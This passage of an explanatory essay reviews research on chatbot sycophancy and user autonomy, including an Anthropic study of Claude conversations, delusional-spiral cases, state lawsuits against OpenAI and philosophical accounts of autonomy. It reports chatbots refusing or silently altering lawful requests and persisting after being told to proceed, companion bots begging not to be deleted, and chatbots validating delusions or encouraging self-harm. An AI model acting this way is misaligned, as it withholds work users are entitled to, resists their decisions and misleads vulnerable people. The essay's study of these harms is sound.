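In the third study, 592 people talked to one of the two chatbots about a problem and then thought about discussing it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (by 0.26). The word "effortful" in the paper's title therefore refers to what people expected after one conversation with a chatbot. The study did not measure whether they later talked to the other person or how much effort it took.

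The fourth study looked at longer-term effects in 1,364 people, who used a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it over three weeks, on topics where agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. They generally preferred to take personal problems to people close to them, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group.

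The sycophantic group also reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. This difference is small. A randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than one from the neutral group about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the chatbot made no difference. The researchers had listed this measure in advance as exploratory. They found no difference in how much time people spent with others.

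After each conversation, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood and were more inclined to act on its advice than people who had used the neutral or the challenging one. Of these ratings, only feeling understood grew over the three weeks. The shift in whom people wanted to ask for advice appeared early and persisted, so the study gives little sign that the effects of agreement build up. However, three weeks is short compared with a friendship, and the chatbots, unlike many commercial products, kept no memory between conversations.

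People in the sycophantic group did not differ significantly from the neutral group in intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that one may be wrong. They also did not rate themselves significantly more favourably than the average person. PsyPost reports that the political experiments did find inflated self-ratings, so this effect may depend on the topic or the comparison group.

People felt better after talking to the sycophantic chatbot, and that emotional support is a real benefit. Affirmation can also be accurate. Someone who habitually takes the blame for other people's behaviour may need to hear that they did nothing wrong. But the short-term comfort did not bring lasting gains in the three-week study. The sycophantic group's emotional well-being was no better than that of the other chatbot groups, and they felt no more understood by the people around them. The participants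 were volunteers from the general population, so the result may not apply to people who are in a crisis or have nobody else to talk to.

*Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions associated with AI, suggests that feeling understood may itself make people more open to a chatbot's influence, whatever the chatbot is validating. This is consistent with the finding that people were more willing to act on the sycophantic chatbot's advice, though it could equally be that people like advice they already agree with.

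### The chatbot people like and the one that makes them think

In the last of the five studies, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, unlabelled and in random order, then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot received 54.6 per cent of the choices, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. Those who picked it mostly said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that theirs was the most objective.

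Braiden Hall and William Hart found a similar conflict between liking a chatbot and learning from it, in a 2026 experiment published in *Computers in Human Behavior*. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes how 438 people chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with a validating chatbot, a challenging one, or a popular model in its default state. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more, felt more drawn to it and were keener to use it again. With the challenging one, they felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth. People enjoyed the default model about as much as the validating one and put in a similar amount of thought.

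The last result matters most for everyday use, because few people instruct a chatbot to argue with them. Lee gives only the direction of the effects, not their size. The study also did not test whether anyone made a better decision. Longer messages can be a sign of deeper thought, but people also write more when they have to defend themselves.

People's preference for agreement would be less worrying if they knew that they were getting comfort instead of an independent opinion. Some of Cheng's participants didn't seem to know this, since they described the agreeable chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, 7 per cent of comments on the agreeable chatbot mentioned objectivity, compared with 8 per cent for the critical one, and the difference was not significant. So there is no evidence here that people found agreement more objective than criticism,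 but they did not spontaneously describe it as less objective either.

In the second imagined-dilemma experiment, agreement had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. It isn't clear which came first, because participants may have judged the adviser objective after accepting its verdict. On politics, PsyPost reports that participants saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as biased, although the researchers had instructed both to take a side.

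### Does feeling right mean feeling in control?

In these experiments, researchers varied how much a chatbot agreed with people and measured their conviction, willingness to apologise, trust, enjoyment and desire to return. Each of these is relevant to agency but could change while a person's sense of agency stayed the same. The results don't include a rating of whether people felt they had reached their conclusions themselves.

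Ruth can fully accept that she left Tom off the guest list and still think she was right to do so. Her sense of agency concerns whether she caused his exclusion, not whether she owes him an apology. The second question is about blame, as were the questions Cheng's participants answered. An agreeable chatbot could therefore make people less willing to apologise without weakening their sense that they caused what happened.

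Conviction is ambiguous because someone may be sure of a conclusion after thinking it through or after an adviser they trust has confirmed it. Both people might rate themselves 6 out of 7 for being in the right, although the first has done much more of their own reasoning. Someone who wants to use a chatbot again can also still be in control, just as a driver who relies on a map can still choose the destination.

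*How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning* (Choudhary, Dastgeer and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring autonomy directly, although it is a survey rather than an experiment. It covered 542 students at ten universities in Saudi Arabia who used generative AI for coursework. The students rated statements such as "The AI rarely tells me directly that I am mistaken" and answered questions about their dependence on AI and how independently they planned, carried out and checked their own studies.

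Students who saw their AI as more sycophantic were more likely to leave planning and checking to it (a standardised coefficient of 0.38). Students who did this more were more dependent on AI (0.45), and more dependent students were less autonomous (−0.30). Multiplying the three coefficients gives about −0.05, so a student one standard deviation higher in perceived sycophancy would be only about 0.05 standard deviations lower in autonomy by this route. In a separate analysis, none of the combinations of factors that went with high autonomy included high sycophancy.

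The measure covers study habits, so it is closer to autonomy than to the feeling of control in the moment. Choudhary and colleagues also acknowledge that a survey taken at one point in time can't show which way the effect runs. Independent students may see less flattery because they ask their AI for criticism, while dependent students may never test whether it would disagree. To test whether the AI's agreeableness affects independence, a university could randomly assign students an agreeable or a challenging AI tutor for a term, then compare how well the two groups plan and check their work without it.

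## How often do chatbots displace users' own judgement in ordinary use?

In the largest study so far, fewer than one conversation in a thousand showed severe potential for any given kind of distortion. Milder cases were far more common, especially when people discussed relationships. These figures describe only risk, because a transcript seldom shows what the user went on to believe or do. Reports of people who became delusional while using chatbots show how serious the harm can be, but not how often it happens or how much of it the chatbots caused.

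### What counts as displaced judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions conflict with their values. An exchange with a chatbot is disempowering if it moves someone in any of these directions.

One example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince them that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. It might pressure them into ranking economic needs above wildlife when that isn't their real view. Or it might draft a public comment that misstates their position, which they submit because they are short of time.

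Losing a skill does not by itself displace a person's judgement. Someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars can still go where they want. Taking advice displaces judgement only if it leads to false beliefs, or to judgements or actions at odds with the person's values.

Since a transcript rarely reveals someone's values, the researchers mainly measured the potential for each kind of harm. They compare this potential to the risk created by a doctor's control over a patient's treatment and much of what the patient understands about it. The risk exists even if the doctor never abuses that control.

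The potential for reality distortion depends mostly on what the chatbot says, such as whether it confirms a doubtful belief, while the potential for value judgement distortion and action distortion depends largely on how much of the judging and deciding the user leaves to the chatbot. A conversation can therefore get a high rating for action distortion even if the chatbot's advice was excellent and the user never regretted taking it.

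### How the researchers rated 1.5 million conversations

The sample contained 1,499,397 conversations from Anthropic's consumer service, Claude.ai, between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, nobody read them. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three kinds of potential. When a rating was moderate or severe, Opus also looked for signs of actual harm, such as regret or actions based on a false belief.

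To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 other conversations on seven scales, covering the three kinds of potential and four risk factors. Opus chose the same level in 74 per cent of the 350 ratings and came within one level in 96 per cent. Coming within one level is fairly easy, because a model that always answered "mild" would do so on everything the person didn't label "severe".

The rates for severe cases are especially uncertain. Opus rated about 1,140 conversations severe for reality distortion. If it had wrongly given that rating to 1 in 200 of the conversations it read, almost half of these ratings would be mistakes. A check on 50 conversations can't rule out an error that rare. Haiku also missed some cases. In a separate test, it discarded about 12 per cent of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe for at least one kind of potential.

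The results contain some visible mistakes. One group of conversations, in which users supposedly submitted to Claude as their master, included 15 to 20 cases where phrases like "Problem solved, my master" appeared in computer code or Claude's replies, so the master was presumably the user. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

### How common the risk was

The table combines the researchers' descriptions of each level with the approximate rates that Anthropic published in its own summary of the study.

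| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Leaves a minor error uncorrected (1 in 60) | Validates a questionable belief (1 in 245) | Confirms a delusion or invents information (1 in 1,300) |
| Value judgement distortion | User occasionally asks for its view on values (1 in 70) | User regularly treats it as a judge of right and wrong (1 in 210) | User systematically leaves moral judgement to it (1 in 2,100) |
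| Action distortion | User asks about minor decisions (1 in 47) | User hands over some significant decisions (1 in 113) | User hands over many decisions across areas of life (1 in 6,000) |

Moderate and severe cases together made up at most about 1.9 per cent of all conversations. The share was about 8 per cent for relationships and lifestyle, although Anthropic's summary puts it nearer 9.5 per cent, and about 5 per cent each for health and for society and culture. It was below 1 per cent for software development, which featured in about 40 per cent of conversations. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on what people use Claude for, and would be higher if fewer users were programmers, even if Claude behaved the same.

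Ruth's exchange about Tom would fall in the riskiest category. Under the rating instructions, a confident claim about another person's feelings or motives counts as a factual claim. But her chatbot only told her what repeated cancellations "often" mean, and did so in a single reply, so Opus would probably have rated the exchange mild at most. The rating would have been higher if the chatbot had assured her over twenty messages that Tom was definitely avoiding her.

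To show what a low rate means at scale, the researchers imagine a chatbot that handles 100 million conversations a day. At a rate of 0.076 per cent, 76,000 of those conversations would have severe reality distortion potential. This estimate assumes that other chatbots and their users resemble Claude and its users. It counts conversations rather than people, so one person who returned every day could add to the total each time.

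### From potential to actual harm

Opus flagged signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018 per cent. The researchers looked for these signs in both moderate and severe cases, which together made up about 0.48 per cent of conversations, so about one in ten of those cases showed signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. The 0.048 per cent is therefore not a share of the 0.076 per cent of conversations rated severe.

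The true rates may be higher, because each transcript covers only one conversation. Someone who sends a message and regrets it a week later may never tell the chatbot. Ruth's transcript would not mention the guest list or Tom's mother's illness, so nobody reading it could tell that the chatbot had misled Ruth.

The rates could also be too high. The researchers had only a few confirmed examples to check the ratings of actual harm against. They had none for value judgement distortion, so Opus's failure to detect any cases in the main sample is only weak evidence that there were none.

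A transcript also cannot show whether the user was right. In one group of conversations that Opus rated moderate, Claude told people that their spouses were abusive or manipulative, based only on the user's account. Some of those spouses probably were abusive. Claude's certainty was unjustified in every case, but it would have led to a false belief only where the accusation was wrong.

### What users and Claude did

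The researchers had a model write short descriptions of the risky conversations, grouped similar ones into clusters, and had Opus classify each cluster as a whole. The 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential formed 132 clusters, so each label covered about 55 conversations on average. The findings are therefore more reliable on which patterns were common than on exactly how common they were. The phrases quoted in the summaries are illustrations rather than users' exact words.

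Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs through sycophantic validation. The second most common way was false precision, such as giving a percentage chance that someone was in love with the user. Claude rarely made things up outright. The most frequent subject was what another person thought or felt, as in Ruth's question.

Users usually sought validation and then built on it. In one severe cluster, they described ordinary events, such as technical glitches or coincidences at work, as evidence of surveillance. Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", and the users' suspicions grew into elaborate accounts of organised stalking. In most clusters of this kind, the conversations escalated, as the theory of delusional spirals predicts.

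Conversations about values and actions mostly stayed at the same level. Users asked "am I wrong?" and Claude called a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic", or told the user to leave. When users wanted help with actions, Claude most often gave them a complete script. In one cluster, people asked Claude what to say before sending nearly every message to someone they were attracted to. Claude gave them the exact words, emojis and timing, and they came back for the next instruction.

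Some conversations in the action category seem less worrying. In one moderate cluster, users asked for complete news articles of 1,500 to 2,500 words and gave detailed instructions on style. They contributed little to the writing, but they may have got exactly what they wanted, as someone who hires a ghostwriter does.

The clearest signs of harm came from about 50 cases in which people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, usually to partners, former partners or relatives. Many soon regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. These judgements of agency were made after the event, and they suggest that people can send a message willingly and later disown it. But some of the regret may have come from how things turned out. A message can express someone's values well and still end a relationship, and the sender may then blame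 whoever helped write it.

Most people who had adopted false beliefs did not express regret. In another group of about 50 cases, people acted on such beliefs by cancelling subscriptions, confronting others or ending relationships, and most kept believing them. Their own reports would therefore not have shown that anything was wrong.

Anthropic emphasises in its summary that these users asked for verdicts and scripts and voluntarily gave up their own judgement, rather than being passively manipulated. That fits many of the conversations about actions, but it fits false beliefs less well, because a person who asks "am I crazy?" may want an independent check. If the chatbot says no regardless of the evidence, that person has tried to test their judgement, not chosen to give it up, and has received a misleading result.

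### Who was most at risk

The four risk factors were vulnerability, emotional attachment to the chatbot, dependence on it, and treating it as an authority. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations, and severe forms of the other three were rarer. Potential harm and signs of actual harm generally became more common as each factor became more severe. Attachment and treating the chatbot as an authority were most strongly linked to actual harm.

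These links do not show that attachment makes people easier to mislead. A person may become attached to a chatbot because it keeps confirming what they believe, or turn to it because a crisis has already affected their judgement. The same model also rated the risk factors and the harm from the same transcript, so a dramatic conversation could have raised both ratings.

### Why people give these conversations good ratings

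Claude.ai users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which shares the conversation with Anthropic. The researchers analysed 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. About 80 per cent received a thumbs-up. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average.

Users rated conversations with signs of actual harm to value judgements or actions lower than average. This is partly because the researchers identified these conversations by looking for expressions of regret, and people who regret something are likely to give it a low rating. Users rated conversations with signs of actual reality distortion higher than average, which suggests that they had not noticed the problem.

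The ratings do not show that people prefer to have their judgement displaced, because nobody saw an alternative reply that left more of the decision to them, and the users who gave ratings may differ from those who didn't. Some people may just value a definite answer. But if a developer rewarded a chatbot for thumbs-up clicks, as OpenAI did before its GPT-4o update of April 2025, these ratings could encourage the chatbot to displace users' judgement.

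The researchers therefore tested one of Anthropic's reward models. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies from a chatbot, generated 32 replies to the last message in each, and selected the replies that the reward model scored highest. Selecting replies this way neither reduced nor substantially increased the share that were disempowering. The reward model was less biased towards such replies than the raw ratings might suggest, but it did not reliably discourage them.

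The line between helping users and displacing their judgement is hard to draw. In one example, an overwhelmed user who hasn't eaten asks Claude to "just decide for me". Both replies advise eating first and then returning to the work report. The first is phrased as orders, while the second adds that the user knows the situation best and asks what sounds more doable. The reward model scored the first higher, at 0.838 to −0.139. The model that graded the replies labelled only the first as disempowering, although many tired people would find that reply more helpful.

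### Is the problem growing?

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. Signs of actual reality distortion peaked at about 1 per cent in August, then fell part of the way back.

Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in May, so the new models may have contributed to the increase. But the rate rose over several months, whereas a change in the model alone should have produced a sudden jump. Conversations about personal subjects also became more common, but this explains only part of the rise, since the rate increased within those subjects too.

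Users may also have become more willing to discuss their troubles with Claude, or different users may have begun giving ratings. As models improved, people had fewer basic failures to complain about, so personal conversations could have become a larger share of the ratings without becoming more common overall. The researchers can't separate these explanations. Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined with each generation of its models. If so, changes in users or in who gives ratings are more likely explanations.

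Anthropic has an interest in how these results look, though it published several unflattering ones. *Who's in Charge?* appeared at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, in 2026, and two of its four authors work outside the company. The researchers also published their rating instructions, so other companies could repeat the study on their own chatbots. But outsiders cannot check the ratings against the original conversations, and Anthropic's models both took part in those conversations and rated them.

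### Reported delusional spirals

A random sample of single conversations is not a good way to find the rare user whose beliefs change over weeks. Most of what researchers know about such users comes from the users themselves, their families and journalists.

The New York Times reported two of the best-known cases in 2025. Eugene Torres, an accountant in Manhattan, had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets before he asked it whether reality might be a simulation. He came to believe that he was trapped in a false world, and ChatGPT told him to stop taking his anti-anxiety medication and take more ketamine. Allan Brooks, a recruiter from near Toronto, became convinced over three weeks that he and ChatGPT had discovered a kind of mathematics that could break internet security. He repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether he was deluded, and it reassured him. He stopped believing in the discovery after Google's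 Gemini told him that it was almost certainly not real.

Brooks later helped put researchers in touch with other users for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, which examines 4,761 conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm. A model labelled the 391,562 messages. It classified 37.5 per cent of the chatbots' messages as claiming that the user or their ideas had great significance, and 21.2 per cent as suggesting that the chatbot was sentient. Conversations continued on average more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages.

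The paper gives the share of chatbot messages with signs of sycophancy as over 70 per cent in one place and over 80 per cent in another. Both figures include messages that only summarised what the user had said, as a good listener might. The researchers had no comparison group of equally heavy users who had not come to harm, so they cannot tell whether this much sycophancy is unusual.

The replies to people in crisis are more clearly troubling. The researchers checked by hand all 69 messages they counted as expressing suicidal thoughts. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4 per cent of cases, but encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9 per cent. When users wrote about violence towards others, in 82 messages, the chatbots encouraged it in a third of cases and discouraged it in only 16.7 per cent. One of the 19 participants died by suicide.

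*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collects 185 reports of harm, some from users and some from people who knew them, and rates delusions as present in 102. Because the paper includes only reports of harm, its numbers can't be used to estimate how many chatbot users become delusional.

*DelusionEval* (2026) tests current chatbots on 677 conversation histories taken from the transcripts of 18 people who had experienced delusional spirals. It finds that the chatbots still show behaviours typical of such spirals. This is evidence of how chatbots respond once a conversation has gone wrong, but not of how those responses affect a person.

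### Did the chatbots cause the delusions?

Case reports can show what a chatbot wrote and what the user did next, but not what would have happened without it. People have long worked new technologies such as radio and television into their delusions, which the technology did not necessarily cause. Someone already becoming ill might use a chatbot more and work it into beliefs that would have developed anyway.

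In the chat logs that Mehta and colleagues analysed, the chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6 per cent of their messages and the users in 15.3 per cent of theirs. The chatbots therefore played an active part, but a third factor, such as worsening sleep, could explain some of the apparent influence that chatbots and users had on each other.

An experiment could settle whether agreeable chatbots cause delusions, but it would be unethical to try to make people delusional. It is also unclear whether a chatbot that disagreed would do better, because contradicting people with delusions often doesn't help either. Experiments on ordinary conflicts and politics show that an agreeable chatbot can make people more certain of their views, but the changes were modest and are weak evidence about psychosis.

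### The lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports Iowa's allegations that ChatGPT encourages paranoia, gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves. Arizona alleges that the chatbot sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents what they have told it. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced their delusions.

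OpenAI replied that it has built protections for young users, parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and that no system is perfect. It also said teenagers who use ChatGPT spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average. A small number of teenagers, the users who matter most here, could still be spending many hours a day on it.

These suits followed seven private ones in November 2025 and a December letter from 42 attorneys general demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General announced the first lawsuit by a state, which also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. PPC Land reports that Florida alleges in its complaint that sycophancy was a designed feature of GPT-4o. OpenAI describes the sycophancy in its April 2025 update as an unintended result of combining several changes.

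The Florida complaint also cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio is hard to interpret without knowing what people asked. If most of them were making reasonable requests or checking things they had got right, "yes" was usually the correct answer.

These claims remain allegations until a court tests them. Even a victory for the states might not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's delusions, since a consumer protection case can depend on whether the company misled the public about its product. The lawsuits could produce useful evidence if they make OpenAI's internal records public, including records of how often ChatGPT confirmed delusions in the company's own tests and what the company did about it.

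## Does a chatbot that follows the user's wishes protect the user's agency?

A chatbot that follows a user's wishes protects their agency if those wishes are settled and rest on true beliefs. If the chatbot has helped turn a passing mood into a decision, the user can feel in control while losing some autonomy. Philosophers disagree about what makes a wish a person's own, and on one influential account a decision is still fully the user's even if a chatbot has repeatedly encouraged it. OpenAI and Anthropic both want their chatbots to raise concerns and then leave the choice to the user. This approach protects agency less once the chatbot's earlier replies have shaped the user's judgement.

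### A quarrel and thirty replies

Suppose Daniel's sister Anna tells him over lunch that he does too little for their father. That night he writes to a chatbot that he sometimes feels like never speaking to her again. He has felt this way before, and the feeling has always passed by morning. The chatbot replies that his anger makes sense and that nobody has to put up with constant criticism. He mentions an older quarrel, and the chatbot describes the two quarrels as a pattern.

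After the chatbot has agreed with him in thirty replies, Daniel wants to cut Anna off. He also approves of this desire, because he now sees himself as someone who has finally learnt to protect himself. He asks the chatbot for a message ending contact and sends what it writes. He has got everything he asked for, and he would say the decision was his.

### Why following the user's wishes can protect agency

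A tool that carries out people's intentions lets them do more of what they want. Someone who struggles to write in a second language can use a chatbot to write a firm letter to their landlord. If the chatbot softened the letter because the tenant seemed too angry, the tenant would have less control over the dispute.

Overriding someone's choice for their own good is called paternalism, and a chatbot is badly placed to do it. Daniel has known Anna all his life, while the chatbot knows her only through his messages. If she had humiliated him for years, a chatbot that kept urging him to forgive her would be putting its limited knowledge above his. Paternalism by chatbots is also politically objectionable, because a few companies would be deciding how hundreds of millions of people should live. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) argues that if the company's models chose which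 instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

Chatbots sometimes override people. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, gave fifteen models 145 clear, lawful business requests, such as drafting negotiated payment terms or writing a staff policy, and tested whether they weakened or altered the request without saying so. Claude Opus 5.5 did this on 42.8 per cent of the requests and Claude Fable 5.2 on 29.7 per cent, while the other thirteen models averaged 5.8 per cent. The gap was widest in fields such as law, healthcare and personnel, where a lawful request can still harm a third party, so some of the changes may have protected someone. But users can't accept or reject a change they don't know about.

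AlShikh then challenged 65 of the Claude models' changes over four turns, and in 75.4 per cent of cases the model admitted to substituting its own judgement. These admissions are weaker evidence than they seem, because chatbots pressed by users also admit to mistakes they haven't made.

The public complaints that Yang collected include more personal cases. One assistant refused a technical request because the user had earlier mentioned sleeping badly, and it kept bringing up the user's sleep after being told to go ahead. An engineering student reported that an assistant refused, on safety grounds, to help choose electrical parts while the student was logged in, but gave detailed help with the same request when the student logged out.

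People may also choose to defer. Sharma and colleagues do not regard deference as a problem in itself, since children properly defer to their parents and some adults willingly enter relationships in which they give up authority. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin similarly argued in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) that a person who wants to live under the discipline of a monastery or an army is not less autonomous for that reason alone. Someone who asks a chatbot to plan every meal may have decided that meals aren't worth thinking about.

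Other users want comfort, like those who welcome sycophancy. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) studied people in close relationships with general-purpose chatbots, using about 42,000 Reddit posts and comments, 43 survey responses and 13 interviews. These people tried to keep their companions the way they wanted them by writing standing instructions or moving them to another company's chatbot. They found new safety restrictions and the withdrawal of old models more disruptive than the opinions of friends or the public. They could experience a company's attempt to protect them as a loss of control.

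The researchers recruited in communities devoted to AI companionship, so the study provides little evidence about people who tried it and regretted it. They also suggest that GPT-4o's unusual sycophancy may have led to deeper connections than its developers intended. If so, sycophancy may have helped create the attachment that some people now defend as their own choice, which is the same difficulty Daniel's decision raises.

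### Why it can also fail to protect agency

A message written in anger is poor evidence of what someone wants. Yang calls the direction given in a user's current instruction "present intent", and notes that it may change and need not be a stable preference. Daniel's first message didn't even contain an instruction. He said he sometimes felt like never speaking to Anna again, and the chatbot treated this remark about his mood as the start of a plan.

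A chatbot can also strengthen the wish it follows, as experiments by Cheng and colleagues on personal conflicts suggest. The Integrity Institute argues in *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, a critique of Anthropic's principles, that the main danger is that "flattery changes the user". By the thirtieth reply, a chatbot that follows Daniel's wishes is partly following its own earlier suggestions.

People often need some resistance to find out what they think. If a friend asked Daniel whether he would want Anna at their father's funeral, he might answer at once that of course he would, and realise that he wanted an apology rather than a permanent break. The chatbot agreed with him in thirty replies, which gave him no chance to discover this.

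A chatbot can resist a user without being hostile. Sharma and colleagues draw on Carl Rogers, whose psychotherapy aimed to help clients sense their own values and act on them. Rogers advised accepting the client, but that is different from endorsing the client's judgment of somebody else. A chatbot could tell Daniel that it understands why he is hurt without adding that Anna has a pattern of cruelty.

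Resistance does not always help the user either. Yang's collection includes companion chatbots that begged users not to delete them, and role-playing systems that wrote a user's character as staying after the user had decided to leave. The wishes these chatbots opposed may have been passing or settled, but opposing them suited the product. Whether agreement or resistance protects Daniel therefore depends on which of his wishes are really his own.

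### Endorsing one's own desires

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguishes first-order desires, such as the desire to smoke, from second-order desires about those desires, such as wanting not to want a cigarette. When someone wants a particular desire to move them to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. He compares two drug addicts who will both take the drug. One hates his craving and doesn't want to act on it, while the other is content with it. Frankfurt argues that only the contented addict takes the drug of his own free will, though neither could have resisted it.

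Frankfurt was writing about free will, but many philosophers have used his idea as an account of autonomy. On that account, the conversation made cutting Anna off more Daniel's own act, because he had an urge beforehand that he didn't stand behind, and afterwards he wanted that urge to move him. Frankfurt accepted this kind of conclusion, and held in *Three Concepts of Free Action* (1975) that if people identify with the desires that move them, it does not matter what caused them to identify with those desires.

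A good reason for this view is that every desire has causes, including upbringing, culture and the books a person has read. If only uninfluenced desires counted as a person's own, nobody would have any. But on Frankfurt's account, a chatbot can make a user's choice more authentic just by being more persuasive, as long as it persuades the user to approve of the desire as well as act on it. This implies that leaving Daniel half convinced would be worse than convincing him completely, which is hard to believe.

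Dworkin keeps the idea of reflection but adds a condition, procedural independence. A person must be able to reflect critically on their desires and accept or change them, and other people must not have subverted that ability. Hypnosis and coercive persuasion subvert it, while a good education improves it. The chatbot did nothing as drastic as hypnosis, and Daniel could have questioned any of its replies. But it gave him reasons for only one side, and he took them for a fair assessment. Under Dworkin's distinction, the case depends on whether one-sided agreement subverts reflection or merely fails to improve it, but the distinction does not settle which it does.

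Dworkin also thinks autonomy belongs to long stretches of a life rather than to single acts. On this view, one bad evening would do little damage to Daniel's autonomy if he could still reconsider on Monday. The damage would be greater if he took every family quarrel to the chatbot and gradually stopped questioning his first reactions.

### How the desire came about

In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman made how a desire developed central to whether it is autonomous. On his account, a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development, or would not have resisted it had they paid attention to the process. Nothing may have inhibited their reflection, which must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), Christman put more weight on whether the person would feel alienated from the desire when they considered its history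 under a variety of conditions.

Suppose Daniel rereads the conversation a week later. He might notice that he began with an urge that always passes, and that the chatbot never asked what Anna's month had been like. If he thought "I would never have let a friend wind me up like that", his desire to cut her off would fail Christman's condition. But he might instead think the conversation had helped him admit something he had known for years. The desire would then be his, even though the transcript and the decision were the same.

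Christman's test seems better than Frankfurt's for judging sycophancy, because it allows for the possibility that thirty agreeing replies changed Daniel's standards as well as his decision. That possibility also makes the test difficult to apply. When Daniel rereads the transcript, he may approve of the conversation because of how it changed him. Christman's requirement that approval hold under varied conditions helps. Daniel's approval counts for more if it lasts through a night's sleep, a talk with his father and a kind message from Anna than if he feels it only at midnight with the chatbot open.

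### Autonomy among other people

Relational accounts start from the fact that people develop and exercise autonomy through their relationships. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar collected many of these accounts in *Relational Autonomy* (2000). The accounts differ in how much they require of a person's circumstances for that person to be autonomous.

In *Personal Autonomy and Society* (1998), Marina Oshana argues that people who live under someone else's control lack autonomy even if they are content with it. Daniel's chatbot doesn't control him in this way, because he can close the window whenever he likes. But his decision to cut Anna off also changes his circumstances, because she is one of the few people who tell him that he is wrong. Without her, he depends more on sources that agree with him.

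Andrea Westlund's account in *Rethinking Relational Autonomy* (2009) fits the case more closely. She holds that autonomous people are disposed to answer for their commitments when others challenge them. They must treat the challenge as calling for an answer, though they don't have to win the argument or change their minds. If Daniel's father asks why he has stopped speaking to Anna, Daniel might explain himself and consider the reply, or he might paste the question into the chatbot and send back whatever it writes. He could endorse his decision just as firmly in both cases, but on Westlund's account only the first response would show autonomy.

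Westlund's approach also explains why deference can be harmless. Someone who lets a chatbot plan their meals can usually say why, and would reconsider if a doctor objected. Deference becomes more worrying when the only reason a person can give is that the chatbot said so.

### Why effective action may not be enough

Sharma and colleagues agree that acting effectively is not sufficient. They do not consider a person empowered if coercion, manipulation or other pressure leads them to act on values that are not authentically theirs. By values they mean lasting principles that guide someone across many situations, not shallow preferences. If loyalty to his family is such a principle for Daniel, the message to Anna was effective but worked against what matters to him. A more capable chatbot could enable him to act against his values more thoroughly.

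Sharma's team chose their three criteria for disempowerment because each can lead people to do things they later regret. They also expect such effects to compound. Once Daniel has cut Anna off, she stops calling, and he may take her silence as proof that she never cared. He then makes his next decision in circumstances that the first one created. The team compares this to the way people can "lose themselves" for decades in a relationship.

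This argument doesn't justify a chatbot in correcting people's values. Sharma and colleagues hold that everyone must discover their own values, and that an AI risks disempowering users if it replaces their value judgements with its own, however good its intentions. A chatbot that lectured Daniel on the importance of family would make that mistake.

If people must discover their own values, however, it is unclear how an outsider could know that someone's values are inauthentic. A rater who believes that family comes first may see Daniel's decision as a loss of self, while one who grew up with an abusive brother may see it as overdue. Values also change, sometimes through conversation. Someone who leaves a strict religious community after months of talking to outsiders may seem inauthentic to people who knew them before. Regret is an imperfect guide too, since it may only reflect how things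 turned out.

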